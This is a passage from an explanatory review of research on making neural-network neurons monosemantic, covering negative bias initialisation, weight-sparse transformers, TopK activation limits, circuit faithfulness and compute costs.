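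The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, probably because these filter out interference from other features. Suppose that each feature has a random direction of length 1 in the compressed input, and that a neuron's weights point along one of them. Together, eight other active features would typically raise or lower the neuron's input by about 0.2. A bias of −0.4 would remove most of this interference, but the neuron's own feature at full strength would still produce an output of 0.6, which the outgoing weight could scale back up.

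Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1. No neuron was active at first, so they slowly shrank the biases towards zero over the first half of training so that neurons would begin to respond. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with no increase in loss. A penalty on the absolute activations worked about as well on these sparse features, although the same kind of penalty had failed to align neurons with dense features.

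The method had several limits:

- About 65 neurons remained highly polysemantic. Together they mainly computed a linear adjustment to the network's confidence in its output.
- With 256 to 512 neurons, the negative starting biases slightly raised the loss. They lowered it only when there were more neurons than features.
- When about 128 features were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.
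- When the task was to compute absolute values, negative starting biases were not enough on their own. The networks also needed a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.

The main drawback was that the layers had to be wide, which is a problem for language models if they have many more features than neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by keeping only a fixed, random subset of the connections, but removing even a modest share of them raised the loss considerably.

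### Removing most of the weights

A network can also learn which connections to keep. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each optimizer step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also limited the activations, keeping only the largest quarter of the values wherever a block reads, computes or writes.

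A neuron with few connections can read a feature only if that feature lies on a few coordinates. This gives even the residual stream special axes, because the stream can no longer be rotated freely. After a random rotation, a neuron that had read two of the stream's 2,048 coordinates would have to read nearly all of them, which the limit on weights rules out. The kurtosis of the stream rose as the weights became sparser.

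The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss with everything outside it held at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One of its neurons is active for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

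At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

Neurons outside the chosen circuits are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues describe randomly selected nodes as only "somewhat interpretable", and Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that random neurons are generally "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits. In harder tasks, the team found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. The 16-fold reduction therefore does not show that a typical neuron stands for a single feature.

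Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the surviving weights on text resembling each model's full training data. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a rule for where the removal mattered. A rule passed if it met three conditions:

- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage.
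- Restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%.
- The rule applied to no more than half of the text.

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse weights are evidently easier to explain, but even in the sparse models most nonzero weights had no such rule.

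#### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but showed that the search for circuits can produce misleading ones. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a girl must end in "when" and one about a boy must end in "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although nobody had trained the model on this task. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes. One node responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model.

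Drori set the removed nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues held them at their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori also blames the search method rather than sparse training itself. But a neuron that looks monosemantic within a circuit still needs to be checked in the full model. Gao and colleagues checked some nodes this way, and some but not all of them kept a single meaning across the training data.

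#### The cost of scattered zeros

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which wastes computation.

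### Letting only eight neurons fire

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited the number of active neurons instead. Their MLP computes

MLP(x) = W₂ TopK(ReLU(W₁x))

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, for example, (0.3, 2, 0, 1.1) becomes (0, 2, 0, 1.1). A feature spread over dozens of neurons would lose most of its signal, so the limit favours giving features their own neurons, if the layer has enough neurons.

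The main model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 coordinates. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active for any token. The researchers trained the model on about 4.9 billion tokens of children's stories. To score its neurons, they picked 100 at random and had a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most strongly. The language model then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron, as half of them did. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

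| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one neuron per stream coordinate | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The last two models differ only in the limit, so the limit explains the rise from 0.667 to 0.866. The evidence that width alone helps is weaker, because going from 1,024 to 8,192 dense neurons raised the score by only 0.062 and the confidence intervals overlap.

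The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer was enough to preserve at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its predicted word, and the median was 12 neurons.

A neuron with a high score may still be inactive when its feature is present, because TopK sets its output to zero if eight other neurons are more strongly active. The active test passages were also skewed towards strong activations.

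With this limit, the model needs eight times as many MLP neurons, and so eight times as many MLP weights, to match the loss of the dense model with 1,024. It must also calculate all 8,192 weighted sums for each token to find the eight largest. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the MLPs need about eight times as much computation as those in the dense model. Skipping the inactive neurons when computing the output would reduce this to about four times.

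Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on the number of active neurons. By their fitted formula, a model needs only about 2.3 times the width to compensate for reducing the limit from 64 active neurons to eight. They take this as a sign that extreme sparsity could be practical in larger models, but they tested only five-layer models. With a limit of eight, doubling the chosen width also raised the share of neurons that were almost never active from 3.5% to 22.9%.

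#### Compressing a sparse layer

The researchers then ran the reverse experiment, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the output of one sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron had 80% of its association with about 150 sparse neurons, while each sparse neuron had 80% of its association with about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated functions, including predicting body parts and predicting time expressions. This supports the idea that compressing a wide, sparse computation into fewer neurons creates polysemantic neurons. But the dense layer also lacked the TopK limit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of width.

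### Width, sparse activity and sparse weights

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes features that are rarely active from connections that are mostly absent. The TopK comparison tests only the effect of rare activity, since all the weights stay available. OpenAI's models limit both activity and connections, so the 16-fold reduction in circuit size may not come from sparse weights alone. When Gao and colleagues varied the limit on activity separately, a moderate limit improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but a strict one made it worse. Sparser weights also allowed more nodes to be active at once before their features mixed.

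Making a network wider seems to help mainly when something also encourages its neurons to specialise. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with twice as many neurons as features, and at low learning rates many neurons were still polysemantic. Starting the biases at negative values was enough to change that, without any permanent limit on weights or activity.

None of these methods has produced a near-frontier model whose neurons mostly match single features. The largest SoLU model had about 50 billion parameters, but it showed the smallest gain, and some of its features may have been hidden in weak activations. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. A year later, Barez and colleagues still found it difficult to keep such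 models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way, but they suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense model, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for quotation mark type and carried the change over to the dense model, the latter became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on line endings in code, had a weaker effect.

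Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model designed to be interpretable, which lets users strengthen or suppress particular concepts. The model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that interpretable design can work at a larger scale, but controlling a concept does not require it to have its own MLP neuron.
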